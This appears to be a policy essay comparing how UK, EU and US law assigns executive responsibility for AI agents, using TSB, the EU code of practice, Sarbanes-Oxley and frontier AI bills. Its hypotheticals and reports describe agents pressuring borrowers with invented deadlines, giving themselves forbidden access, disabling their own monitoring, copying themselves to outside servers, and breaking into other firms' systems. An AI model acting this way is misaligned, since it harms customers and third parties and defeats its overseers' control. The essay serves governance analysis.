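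The TSB case suggests part of an answer, because the PRA expected reassessment "on an ongoing basis". For the head of mortgages, that could mean repeating the important tests after each major update and having employees read a weekly sample of the agents' conversations. If the supplier will not say when the model changes, she could let the agents propose repayment plans but require an employee to approve them. Approval would take time, and the earlier evidence about people approving routine requests shows that employees would still miss some problems.

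Suppose an agent, trying to close cases quickly, invents a deadline and frightens a borrower into an unaffordable plan. The manager did not choose that tactic and could not have predicted it exactly. If she had tested for undue pressure, limited what the agents could agree to, and stopped them when the first complaints came in, the regulator would struggle to prove she had acted unreasonably. If she had seen complaints for three months and accepted the supplier's assurance that they were isolated, her case would look much more like Abarca's. She would be answering for how she delegated and supervised the work, and the agent's freedom to choose its own methods would be a reason to expect more of her.

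This is an extrapolation from an ordinary IT project, and a regulator might draw the line elsewhere.

### What Parliament asked for

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which examines financial policy, wanted the regulators to draw that line themselves. It published its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), on 20 January. According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026), the committee criticised the regulators' "wait and see" approach. It urged the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee.

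A week later, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported that legal experts had similar complaints and wanted the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failures. Some people in the industry also argued that holding managers accountable for systems they did not fully understand was too burdensome. The FCA replied that it was reasonable to expect managers to have some understanding of these systems, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026).

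The FCA had meanwhile asked Mills to review how AI might change retail finance. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* explains that the review left the regime unchanged, although the firm expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI. Another law firm, Freshfields (2026), reports that the review called the existing framework a strong foundation but predicted growing pressure on it, including on the rules for senior managers, as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them.

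On 19 October, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), guidance that collects examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms. It covers the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and resilience against disruption, according to Latham & Watkins's analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The guidance is meant to help firms apply existing rules and does not add new ones. On 20 October, Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) reproduced a media alert that summarised the FCA's findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

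The FCA therefore met the committee's deadline, but David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Examples of good practice show a manager what other firms have done well, but they are less useful for finding the minimum she must do to avoid a fine.

A month later, on 24 November, the FCA was more specific about agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of firms and technology suppliers. Albu reports that firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks the systems create, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. An executive could learn all of this without knowing how a neural network works. It is still unclear from the list how much of this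 the senior manager must know herself and how much she can leave to her staff.

### An AI officer for every business

Outside finance, most British companies have no comparable system of named responsibilities. The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill that began in the House of Lords, would require businesses that develop or use AI to designate an AI officer, but it has not become law. The government had a different approach, and in early 2026 it had yet to introduce any general AI legislation of its own, as JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* noted.

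Under the financial regime, a bank has many senior managers, each responsible for the AI in their own area. The bill's AI officer would instead be a single point of contact for AI across the business. The officer would probably know more about the technology than a head of lending does, and could notice that two departments had given the same agent conflicting instructions.

But an AI officer may have little power over the people who decide to use the agents. If the head of sales wants to launch them and the chief executive agrees, an officer without authority to stop the launch can only object. The head of sales may also come to see AI risk as the officer's problem. The financial regime largely avoids this by making the person who runs the business answer for how it runs. An AI officer would be more useful as an adviser to such managers, or with a clear right to block a launch, than as a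 substitute for them.

### Scapegoats and paperwork

The main objection to naming one person is that it invites scapegoating. Large failures usually have many causes, and a company or regulator may find it convenient to blame the named person. TSB's board oversaw the migration, and other executives signed attestations that were identical to Abarca's except for his extra paragraph on SABIS.

That paragraph is also the best reply. Abarca had vouched for SABIS, the board relied on his assurance, and the PRA criticised his grounds for giving it. TSB was fined too, and paid the PRA more than 230 times as much as he did. The danger is greater where a firm names someone who lacks real control. The residual role guards against this because it belongs to the most senior person responsible for the area. A law that created AI officers would need a similar safeguard.

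The other half of the objection is that frightened managers will produce paperwork instead of making systems safer. They may collect letters from suppliers, ask for more reports than anyone can read, or turn down a useful system because nobody will accept responsibility for it. An investigation is unpleasant even if it ends without a fine, and Abarca's case ended five years after the migration. Macfarlanes cites figures showing that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022.

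Defenders of the regime can point out that paperwork did not protect Abarca. TSB had a checklist for every part of the migration and a virtual data room of evidence, and the PRA still asked whether anyone had questioned the supplier's letter. A manager who learned from this would spend less time collecting assurances and more time testing a few of them. But a cautious manager could also conclude that Abarca needed a second letter. Without clearer guidance on what is enough for an AI agent, many managers will probably ask for both tests and a second letter, and some of the extra paperwork will be useless.

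The reforms of 2026 do little about this. The FCA has simplified procedures. For example, firms now have twelve weeks to apply for approval of a temporary replacement, whereas previously they had to obtain approval within that time. The FCA plans to consider broader changes to the senior roles in a second phase, which depends on new legislation.

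## Management duties in the EU's AI code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, places its duties and fines on companies. In Britain, by contrast, financial regulators can fine an executive who fails to take reasonable steps to supervise an AI system. Firms that sell compliance software and training sometimes wrongly tell customers that the Act allows similar fines for executives in every industry. The EU's most detailed account of what boards and executives should do about AI is in a voluntary code of practice.

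### Whom the fines reach

National authorities and the European Commission share enforcement of the Act, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). National authorities can fine "operators", a term that covers businesses that develop, use, import or distribute an AI system. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, a copy of the penalty rules as amended in July 2026, does not mention directors or officers.

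An individual can be an operator in her own right. For example, a self-employed recruiter who uses a program to rank applicants is a "deployer", because the definition quoted in VDE's *Obligations for deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes natural persons. But a chief executive does not become a deployer just because her company uses the same program.

Fines for uses of AI that the Act bans outright are the highest, at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches the limit is €15 million or 3%. The same limit applies when the Commission fines providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, part of its online guide to the Act. A developer with a turnover of €3 billion could therefore have to pay up to €90 million.

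The Commission can fine such a developer only if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Companies act through people, so the Commission may have to examine what executives knew and did. What it finds can raise or lower the company's fine, but Article 101 gives the Commission no power to fine the executives.

Executives can still face indirect consequences. Member states write their own penalty rules, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, recognises that penalties for banned practices may be criminal. Ordinary criminal law may cover the same conduct. A company that has paid a large fine could also try to recover the money from its directors under the company law of its place of incorporation. In Delaware, a company suing its directors for failing to supervise would have to show that they acted in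 bad faith.

### Four responsibilities

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. These are risks of very large-scale harm, for example from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes human control. The Act places this duty on the company but does not specify who inside the company should carry it out.

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments, the eighth of which deals with responsibility for systemic risk. Developers need not sign the code, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. If a company does sign,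 however, the Commission must take its commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

In August 2025 the European Commission (2025) listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. A "management body" in the code may have a supervisory function, like an American board, or an executive function, like the C-suite. The table applies the four parts to an invented developer whose model powers a programming agent.

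| Responsibility | Who holds it | What that person or body does |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board's risk committee | Questions executives about how they assess and reduce risks |
| Ownership | The head of research, and the head of product for released models | Manages the risks of their own work and responds to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | The chief risk officer | Assesses risks and checks whether the safeguards work |
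| Assurance | The head of internal audit, with outside testers where appropriate | Tells the committee whether the whole process is adequate |

A company can adapt this pattern to its own structure, but one that follows it is presumed under the code to have defined responsibilities properly. In a small company, one board member can take the committee's place.

The head of research owns the risks because she controls the work that creates them. The British regime follows the same principle. The chief risk officer must not run research or product development, since he would then be checking his own decisions. The AI officer proposed in the House of Lords could cause confusion over who owns the risks, which this division largely avoids.

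The management body has to oversee whether people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power to carry them out. Computing power matters because testing a model means running it, often thousands of times. If a chief risk officer has to borrow computing power from the head of research, he depends on her to get the evidence he needs to question her decisions.

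Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture, in which employees can question decisions and report concerns without retaliation. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the research organisation METR wrote from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer, covers responsibilities, resources and risk culture in one section. Grouping them makes sense because assigning responsibility for risks achieves little if the engineer who notices a problem is afraid to report it.

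### When the executives disagree

Suppose the head of research at the invented company wants agents to run experiments overnight, without anyone approving the individual steps. The chief risk officer's team tests this 400 times, and in six runs an agent gives itself access to machines it was not supposed to use. The chief risk officer wants to delay the launch by a month. The head of research thinks six harmless incidents are acceptable and that a rival will get ahead.

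Under the code, one executive owns the risk and the chief risk officer must monitor it. The code does not give the chief risk officer a veto over unattended runs or reserve the decision to approve them for the board. He can take his results to the risk committee, but if it does not meet for another six weeks, the agents may already be running by then. The company could solve this with a rule that only the committee may approve unattended runs, or that the chief risk officer may suspend them until the committee meets.

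If an agent then causes serious damage, the head of research has to manage the response and explain her decision. The chief risk officer has to show that he reported what he found, and the auditor may have to explain why nobody noticed that the trials used an older model. The board could dismiss any of them. If the Commission found that the company had managed the risk negligently, the company would pay the fine.

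If shareholders sued in Delaware, regular reports from the chief risk officer and the auditor would help protect the committee's members, as similar reports protected Boeing's directors. But members who read that agents had given themselves forbidden access, and who understood that this was illegal, would lose much of that protection if they did nothing.

### Human oversight at companies that use AI

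Most companies use AI systems developed by others. The Act has binding rules for these companies too if a system is "high-risk", which includes many systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 26 of the Act, a company must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the company has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the supplier and the authorities.

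None of these people has to be an executive. An insurer could assign oversight of an agent that handles claims to an experienced claims manager, provided she knew how the agent could go wrong and had the power to overrule it. She would probably not have enough authority if she could stop it only with permission from a vice-president who had promised the board faster payments. She would lack support if she had to review 600 claims a day.

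According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often assume that an organisation chart satisfies the rule. A chart shows who is supposed to supervise a system, but not that they have been trained or have ever stopped it.

The rule covers the people who watch the system, but it does not specify which executive may decide to let an agent work without approval for each step. A company could choose excellent supervisors and still give them a system that acts too quickly for anyone to supervise.

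Companies that supply high-risk systems will have to assign responsibilities a little higher in the hierarchy. The European Commission's *Article 17* requires a written accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of "the management and other staff" for matters such as testing, risk management and incident reports. The company decides which manager is responsible for what. A European standard on how to organise this appeared in July 2026, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026).

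None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, but a law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent that gets a new model every few months might lose that exemption quickly, although the law does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

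For financial institutions that already have to follow EU financial rules on internal governance, complying with those rules counts as monitoring the AI system. Who must supervise AI at a bank therefore depends on financial law, which is much clearer about the duties of the bank's leaders.

### Laws that bind the management body

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Article 5 makes the management body ultimately responsible for risks from information technology. The body must approve the company's strategy for those risks, assign roles and set a budget. It must also approve the policy on technology suppliers and arrange to be told about major incidents and important changes to suppliers' services. Its members must keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training.

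The NIS2 directive sets similar cybersecurity duties in other industries. According to the Council of the EU, it covers 11 highly critical sectors, including energy and transport, as well as some less critical ones. Under Article 20, management bodies must approve the company's security measures and oversee how it carries them out, and their members must take training. Member states must also ensure that management bodies can be held liable if the company breaks the rules on those measures. Each country defines that liability in its own law, so the consequences for directors may differ between countries.

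Neither law covers a company merely because it develops AI, and the AI Act requires less of such a company's directors. The Act's general training duty concerns staff and others who operate or use AI systems on a company's behalf. Since the July 2026 amendments, companies have only had to take measures to support these people's understanding of AI, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level.

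An AI law modelled on DORA and NIS2 would require the invented developer's board to approve the limits within which agents may act alone. The directors could no longer say that the matter never reached them, because their approval would be on record. They would also have to learn enough to understand why six bad runs in 400 might matter. At a company that buys its agents, DORA's rule on suppliers could become a duty to tell the board when the supplier makes an important change to the underlying model. Depending on national law, directors could be liable for neglecting these tasks even without proof of bad faith.

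The comparison with cybersecurity has weaknesses. Experts broadly agree that backups and limits on system access help, so a board can ask whether the company has them. Experts agree much less on what makes a self-directing agent safe, so directors might conscientiously approve limits that turn out not to work. DORA and NIS2 also mainly protect a company's own systems and services, whereas an AI law would have to cover the harm that a company's agents do to outsiders.

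### The Commission's first cases

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models and order a company to reduce a risk. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the same access to a model that the developer's own employees have, and in urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Those proceedings are against the provider. If the provider answers the Commission's preliminary findings, it must prove that the sender is authorised to act for it. The sender could be a lawyer, so no named executive has to certify that the answer is true, though the Commission can fine the company if the answer is misleading.

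The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, has wider powers over systems, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own model. Its inspectors can enter business premises in the EU and ask staff for explanations. An executive could therefore have to explain a decision, which is the mildest of the four senses of answering for AI.

In October the AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Euronews first reported the requests in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office considered them insufficient, as Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the office's first requests to developers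 covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. No proceedings had begun, and the Commission had not accused either company of breaking the law.

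The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing. That reading would mean the Act does little to regulate the stage at which a head of research may let an agent act freely before anyone outside the company has seen it. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it might instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Under that reading, the Commission could ask who was responsible for the risk of an escape, who checked the test environment and what the board was told. Both companies committed to being able to answer such questions when they signed the code.

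The Commission can fine a developer, or it can accept the developer's offer to change how it manages a risk and make that offer binding. For instance, OpenAI or Anthropic might promise that a named executive will approve every test in which an agent could reach the internet. This voluntary assignment of responsibility would then become a legal obligation for that company, and the Commission could reopen the case if the company broke it.

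## American frontier AI bills: duties on the company, duties on named people

American lawmakers, like those in the EU, have placed most duties for frontier AI (the most capable models) on the companies that develop it. California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring a senior executive to sign a yearly statement about the company's compliance. Congress has required similar signatures in financial law since 2002.

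### Signing the accounts

After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, senior executives claimed they had not known their companies' accounts were false. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act partly to remove that excuse. Under section 302, the chief executive and the head of finance of a public company must certify every quarterly and annual report, stating that they have read it and that, to their knowledge, it contains no important falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances.

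An executive who knew nothing could honestly sign a statement limited to their own knowledge. Section 302 therefore also makes both officers responsible for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its figures accurate. They certify that they have designed controls that bring important information to them and have recently evaluated whether those controls work. They must also tell the outside auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by managers.

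Section 906 requires a second statement and makes it a crime to give a false one. An officer who certifies the report knowing that it does not meet the legal requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer acted wilfully, the maximum is twenty years and $5 million.

Before signing a certification, many chief financial officers ask the managers below them to sign similar statements about their own divisions. A factory manager who knows that her unsold goods are worthless must then either report it or sign a false statement. Certification can therefore bring out information that managers would otherwise have kept to themselves, and this is the best argument for using it in AI law.

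It has been less effective at punishing executives. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the new offence. Five former heads of finance pleaded guilty to taking part in the company's accounting fraud, and some testified against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later, a judge in a shareholders' suit ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. The shareholders had to meet a lower standard of proof than the prosecutors, who had to prove beyond reasonable doubt what Scrushy knew.

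Researchers disagree about how much investors valued the signatures. In the summer of 2002, shortly before the Act passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to certify their recent accounts under oath. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that the stock market barely reacted. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied only bank holding companies and found that the shares of those that certified early rose on the day they did so. Investors may have valued a signature more at banks because outsiders find it hard to judge what a bank owns. If so, signatures could be useful for AI too, since outsiders know even less about an unreleased model.

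In 2008 the accounting researchers Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys reported that after the Act came into force in 2002, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but relied more on real business decisions to reach their profit targets. A company might cut research spending or offer discounts at the end of a quarter. Such decisions can harm the company, but the resulting accounts are accurate, so an executive can safely sign them.

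In 2014, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on the Act. They concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved, but found only weak evidence that the Act was the cause. The Act changed many things at once, including the regulation of auditors, and it applied to almost every public company, so researchers had few unaffected companies for comparison. The studies therefore give modest support to certification as part of a larger system of controls and audits, but little evidence of what a signature would achieve alone.

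### Who owes what

The California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a lighter law, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026.

The main federal text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill by Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July. It has not become law, and it will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before the next one begins on 3 January 2027.

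California lawmakers introduced two further bills, AB 1 and SB 27, on 7 December 2026. Neither has had a vote, and the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. For AB 1, the table relies on a summary by the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). For SB 27, it relies on *Analyzing SB 27*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026).

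| Text | Who owes the duty? | Must a named officer sign or be designated? | Does the board appear? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley (in force) | The company, its chief executive and its head of finance | Both officers sign every quarterly and annual report | The audit committee hears about weak controls and fraud | Officers who knowingly certify a false report face fines and prison |
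| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | The chief technology officer or someone more senior signs each year; the developer also designates senior personnel | Directors receive employees' safety complaints every quarter | The developer |
| SB 53 (in force) | The developer | No | Directors of large developers receive employees' safety complaints every quarter | The developer, up to $1 million per violation |
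| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer | No officer signs; outside auditors and assessors do | No | The developer, usually up to $1 million per violation per day; people who wilfully defy an emergency order face fines and prison |
| AB 1 (introduced) | The developer | None in the sponsor's summary | Not in the sponsor's summary | The sponsor's summary gives no penalties |
| SB 27 (introduced) | Very large developers | None in Lifland and colleagues' analysis | Not in Lifland and colleagues' analysis | The company, through daily fines |

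Only SB 1047, which was vetoed, clearly required an executive's signature. Directors receive complaints under both California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, but neither bill gives them a decision to make. Under the FRONTIER Act, individuals can face prison, but only for defying a direct government order. An executive who supervised AI agents badly without defying such an order would face no personal penalty under the act.

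### The signature California gave up

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and designate senior personnel to make sure employees and contractors followed it. An outside auditor would have assessed the "designation and empowerment" of these people every year. Empowerment matters because a company can give someone a title without the authority to stop a project. But the bill did not specify how senior the designated people had to be, and it set no penalty for them if they failed.

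The yearly statement went to California's attorney general. In it, the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to describe how he or she had verified the company's compliance, including the documents reviewed, the tests performed and any outsiders relied on. Under such a rule, Carlos Abarca of TSB would have had to list his supplier's weak letter among his evidence, and a reader might have asked why he had so little other evidence.

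The officer also had to assess the risk that the safety protocol might be insufficient even if everyone complied with it. This is sensible for a self-directing AI system, which may find a harmful course of action that nobody considered when writing the protocol. But the developer didn't need the officer's signature to launch the model, because the first statement was due within 30 days after the developer released the model or began using it for something other than training and testing.

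An earlier draft of the California bill would have required the officer to certify compliance "under penalty of perjury". Perjury in California means wilfully stating as true something one knows to be false, and is punishable by up to four years in prison. The final text kept the signature requirement but dropped those words.

The remaining penalties applied to developers. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or threatened public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, the maximum was $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for later ones. The attorney general could also seek damages. If a group of companies had structured itself to avoid liability, a court could make affiliated companies pay too, but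 this provision did not extend to executives.

An officer who signed a false statement that harmed nobody would therefore have faced little legal risk under SB 1047 itself. Fraud laws might have applied, and the officer could have lost the job. The signature would also have made it difficult for the officer to claim later that someone else was responsible for safety.

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, not that it required an officer's signature. After vetoing it, he asked a group of experts to suggest a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis of the bill that followed. SB 53 did not include the signature requirement.

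### A law built on disclosure

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The company must describe its internal governance, but it decides who is in charge of what. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation, according to the National Law Review.

Ziosi (2026) calls this approach "trust but verify". Developers have much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose evidence about how those safeguards work. This avoids locking in rules for a technology that may soon change. It also makes personal accountability harder to add, because a regulator cannot easily punish an executive for missing a standard that the company wrote and can rewrite.

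SB 53's less prominent rules on internal reporting may matter more to directors. Large developers must give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns about catastrophic risks or violations of the law. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports with its officers and directors, except anyone the employee accuses.

This matters in Delaware, where directors answer only for warnings that reached them, and where an employee's complaint may count as a warning, as in the Regions Bank case. If an engineer reports that agents are breaking into other companies' systems, and the board's quarterly papers include her report, the directors cannot claim that nobody told them. A shareholders' suit based on her report might be significant even for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, for which California's fine for failing to report an incident is trivial.

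SB 53's rules on reporting to the government are weaker. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury, but an agent can break into a company and copy its data without injuring anyone. Deception by a model also counts if it subverts the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. Bauer-Kahan argues that it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, met the threshold.

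New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Ziosi reports that SB 53 also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

### Outsiders sign the federal reports

The FRONTIER Act would apply the disclosure approach nationally and add more outside checks. Its duties increase with company size. A large developer is one that, over three years, has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. It would also normally send the Department of Commerce a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models.

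A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also need a government-licensed assessor. The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards and governance were adequate.

The FRONTIER Act requires the auditor to assess in its report how the company designates and empowers the senior personnel who carry out its framework. SB 1047 used almost the same wording, but it also directly required the company to designate such people. The FRONTIER Act requires only that the framework describe "internal governance practices", although the Commerce Department could add detail through regulations. The company must name someone to receive the government's inquiries, but that person could be a junior lawyer with no influence over research.

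The people who have to sign are outsiders. The lead auditor certifies the audit's results. The lead assessor certifies that the assessment is accurate and leaves out nothing important, and that the organisation is qualified and free from conflicts of interest. The developer then has fourteen days to explain in writing how it will correct any weaknesses. The assessor signs an opinion on whether this plan is adequate, but nobody at the developer has to sign the plan itself.

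This gap is strange because the assessor can say what is wrong, but only the company's executives can promise the money, staff and delays needed to correct it. A chief executive who had to sign the fourteen-day response would at least have to know what the company was promising. The assessor also risks little by signing. An assessor who does poor work can lose the licence, but people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

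Even without a signature, the assessments could affect directors. The company must publish a summary of each one within 30 days, so a board would find it hard to remain unaware of a serious weakness. Directors could face a claim in Delaware if they learned from an assessment that the company was breaking the law and let it continue, but probably not if they only rejected a stronger safeguard as too expensive. The FRONTIER Act does not expressly make it a violation to reject an assessor's recommendation.

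The Act also prohibits a developer from knowingly giving inaccurate information in the report it publishes with a new model. In a large company, it may be hard to prove that anyone did this knowingly. Suppose an engineer has seen an agent switch off its own monitoring, and the team that writes the public report has not heard about it. If the report states that the monitoring worked throughout, the company has published something false, but the people who wrote it did not know that.

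A similar problem affects incident reports. The developer has 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts that make it reasonable to believe one has occurred. Because a company learns things through its people, if the only evidence is in an agent's activity log, the 72 hours may not start until an employee reads it. A company that reads its logs promptly could face an earlier deadline than one that ignores them. Starting the 72 hours when the company reasonably should have known would remove this advantage.

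### Prison for defying an order

The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company uses the model only internally. In an urgent case, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding, without giving the company advance notice. That order would last up to 45 days in most cases. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it.

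A company that violates an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who wilfully violates it, or wilfully directs or induces someone else to, could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation and ten years in prison. This applies to executives and also to an engineer who knows about the order and keeps the model running.

At the invented developer from the discussion of the EU's code, the head of research wants agents to run experiments overnight. Suppose the Secretary orders the company to stop using the model internally, and she tells her team to finish the current experiments first, which takes three days. The company could owe $30 million, and she could go to prison. Prosecutors would need to show only that she knew about the order and wilfully directed people to break it, not what she understood about neural networks.

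Suppose she obeys and her team shuts down every agent it knows about, but one agent had already started a copy of itself on a rented server, and the copy keeps running. The company could still owe the daily penalty, because the civil clause does not require intent. The head of research would not be guilty of a crime, since she did not wilfully direct anything. Her position would change if she found out about the copy on Tuesday and let it run until Friday because the results looked promising.

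This is one of the clearer accounts of what leaders should answer for when an AI system takes actions they did not choose. The company is liable for the steps the agent took on its own, while an individual is criminally liable for what she knowingly did after a clear order. The drawback is that the individual's liability begins very late, when the government believes a catastrophe may be close. No one faces a personal penalty for the decision, made weeks earlier, to let agents work overnight without supervision.

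Other federal proposals from 2026 rely on large penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act would impose up to $20 million a day, and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar includes criminal penalties. Senators have also discussed a duty of care for AI developers. A larger maximum fine does not by itself make any executive accountable, since shareholders ultimately bear the cost. Whether executives are liable under any such bill depends largely on whether "person" includes the people who run the company, and on what the bill requires them to have known.

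The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would also prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas that SB 53 covers or AB 1 would expand: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside assessments and incident reports. It would preserve state laws of general application that do not target AI developers. Delaware's duty of oversight appears to fall into that category, so shareholders could still sue directors.

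Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, would override state and local laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). It is a bipartisan discussion draft, and nobody has formally introduced it.

### California tries again

AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally, not just before releasing it. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*, the bill also treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk in its own right. The state's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

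AB 1 would also place evaluators chosen by the state inside large frontier developers, which Bauer-Kahan defines as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A head of research would find it harder to hide bad news if an evaluator saw the same test results. But a company might treat the evaluator's silence as approval. The AI officer proposed in Britain's House of Lords could create the same problem. AB 1 would be safer if it stated plainly that the developer's own executives remain responsible.

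Under AB 1, developers would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. A company cannot count on assembling its board in an hour, so it would have to decide in advance who can call the government without asking the chief executive. If an agent disrupted a hospital's computers at three in the morning, for example, someone already on duty would need that authority. The one-hour deadline might therefore lead companies to assign responsibility more clearly than a general duty of good governance would.

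SB 27, by State Senator Josh Becker, would slow AI development more directly. It would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year. From April 2027, it would cap the share of computing power they may use for this work. They would also have to wait a set period after changing a model before using it to automate their research. The bill does not yet specify the cap or the length of the wait. Companies would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research, customers and reducing risks, according to Newsweek.

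Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they worry that its penalties are too weak. A company could owe $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, per violation per day, but the bill does not yet specify the percentage. Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, and it has no criminal penalties. If the percentage is low, a company that thinks it is close to a decisive lead might pay the penalties rather than comply.

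### What an executive could sign

Requiring a signature would help an engineer's discovery reach the people writing the report. If the chief technology officer had to certify the report, she would probably ask the heads of research and security to sign for their own parts first, and they would have to ask their teams. The engineer might still keep quiet, but at least one person would have a strong reason to ask.

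One objection to requiring an executive to vouch for these systems is that nobody understands them well enough. A head of finance can sign for thousands of transactions she has never seen because accounting standards define what fair accounts look like and an auditor can count the goods in the warehouse. There is no comparable agreement about what makes a self-directing agent safe. If the law required an executive to certify that an agent "poses no unreasonable risk", a careful person might refuse, and the company could give the job to someone less careful.

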